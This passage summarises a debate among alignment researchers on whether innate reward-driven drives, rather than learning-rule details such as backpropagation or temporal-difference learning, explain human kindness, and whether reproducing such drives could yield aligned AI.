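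On this view, the reward signals matter more than the details of the update rule. Byrnes thinks people are kind mostly because of innate drives and less because of upbringing. He guesses that the drives relevant to AI safety would take hundreds of lines of pseudocode to describe, and says nobody knows what those lines are. The formula for M supports part of his position, because a deep critic needs a way to distribute M among its weights, and it could use either backpropagation or a local rule without changing the reward signals.

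Byrnes thinks that temporal-difference learning is a much cruder tool than gradient descent. His evidence is that a person can keep a secret desire for years. Belrose asked why anyone should expect the human reward system to remove all such desires, which seems like a strong objection. If having the desire causes no unexpected loss of reward, nothing prompts the brain to change it, and even an exact gradient of the same objective might leave it alone. The example therefore does not show whether the desire persists because the learning rule is crude or because the reward system does not penalize it.

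Belrose also said that her argument covers any system whose developers optimise its weights directly rather than relying on prompts or "carrot-and-stick incentives", whether or not the system resembles a language model. Feedback alignment and equilibrium propagation would fit that description because they send each unit a specific error. A three-factor rule driven only by a broadcast reward is closer to such incentives, even if engineers can read every weight.

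Seth Herd agreed with Byrnes that innate drives matter but doubted that copying them would be enough. He argued that the drives evolved to work in ordinary human environments and might not produce an aligned agent under very different training. Belrose and Pope had stressed that the drives are simple, and Byrnes asked why their simplicity matters if nobody knows what the drives are. Sotala guessed they meant that simple drives should take less theory and trial and error to reproduce, given the ability to experiment on minds and inspect an AI's internals. Nobody has yet specified the drives well enough to test this by training a system on them.
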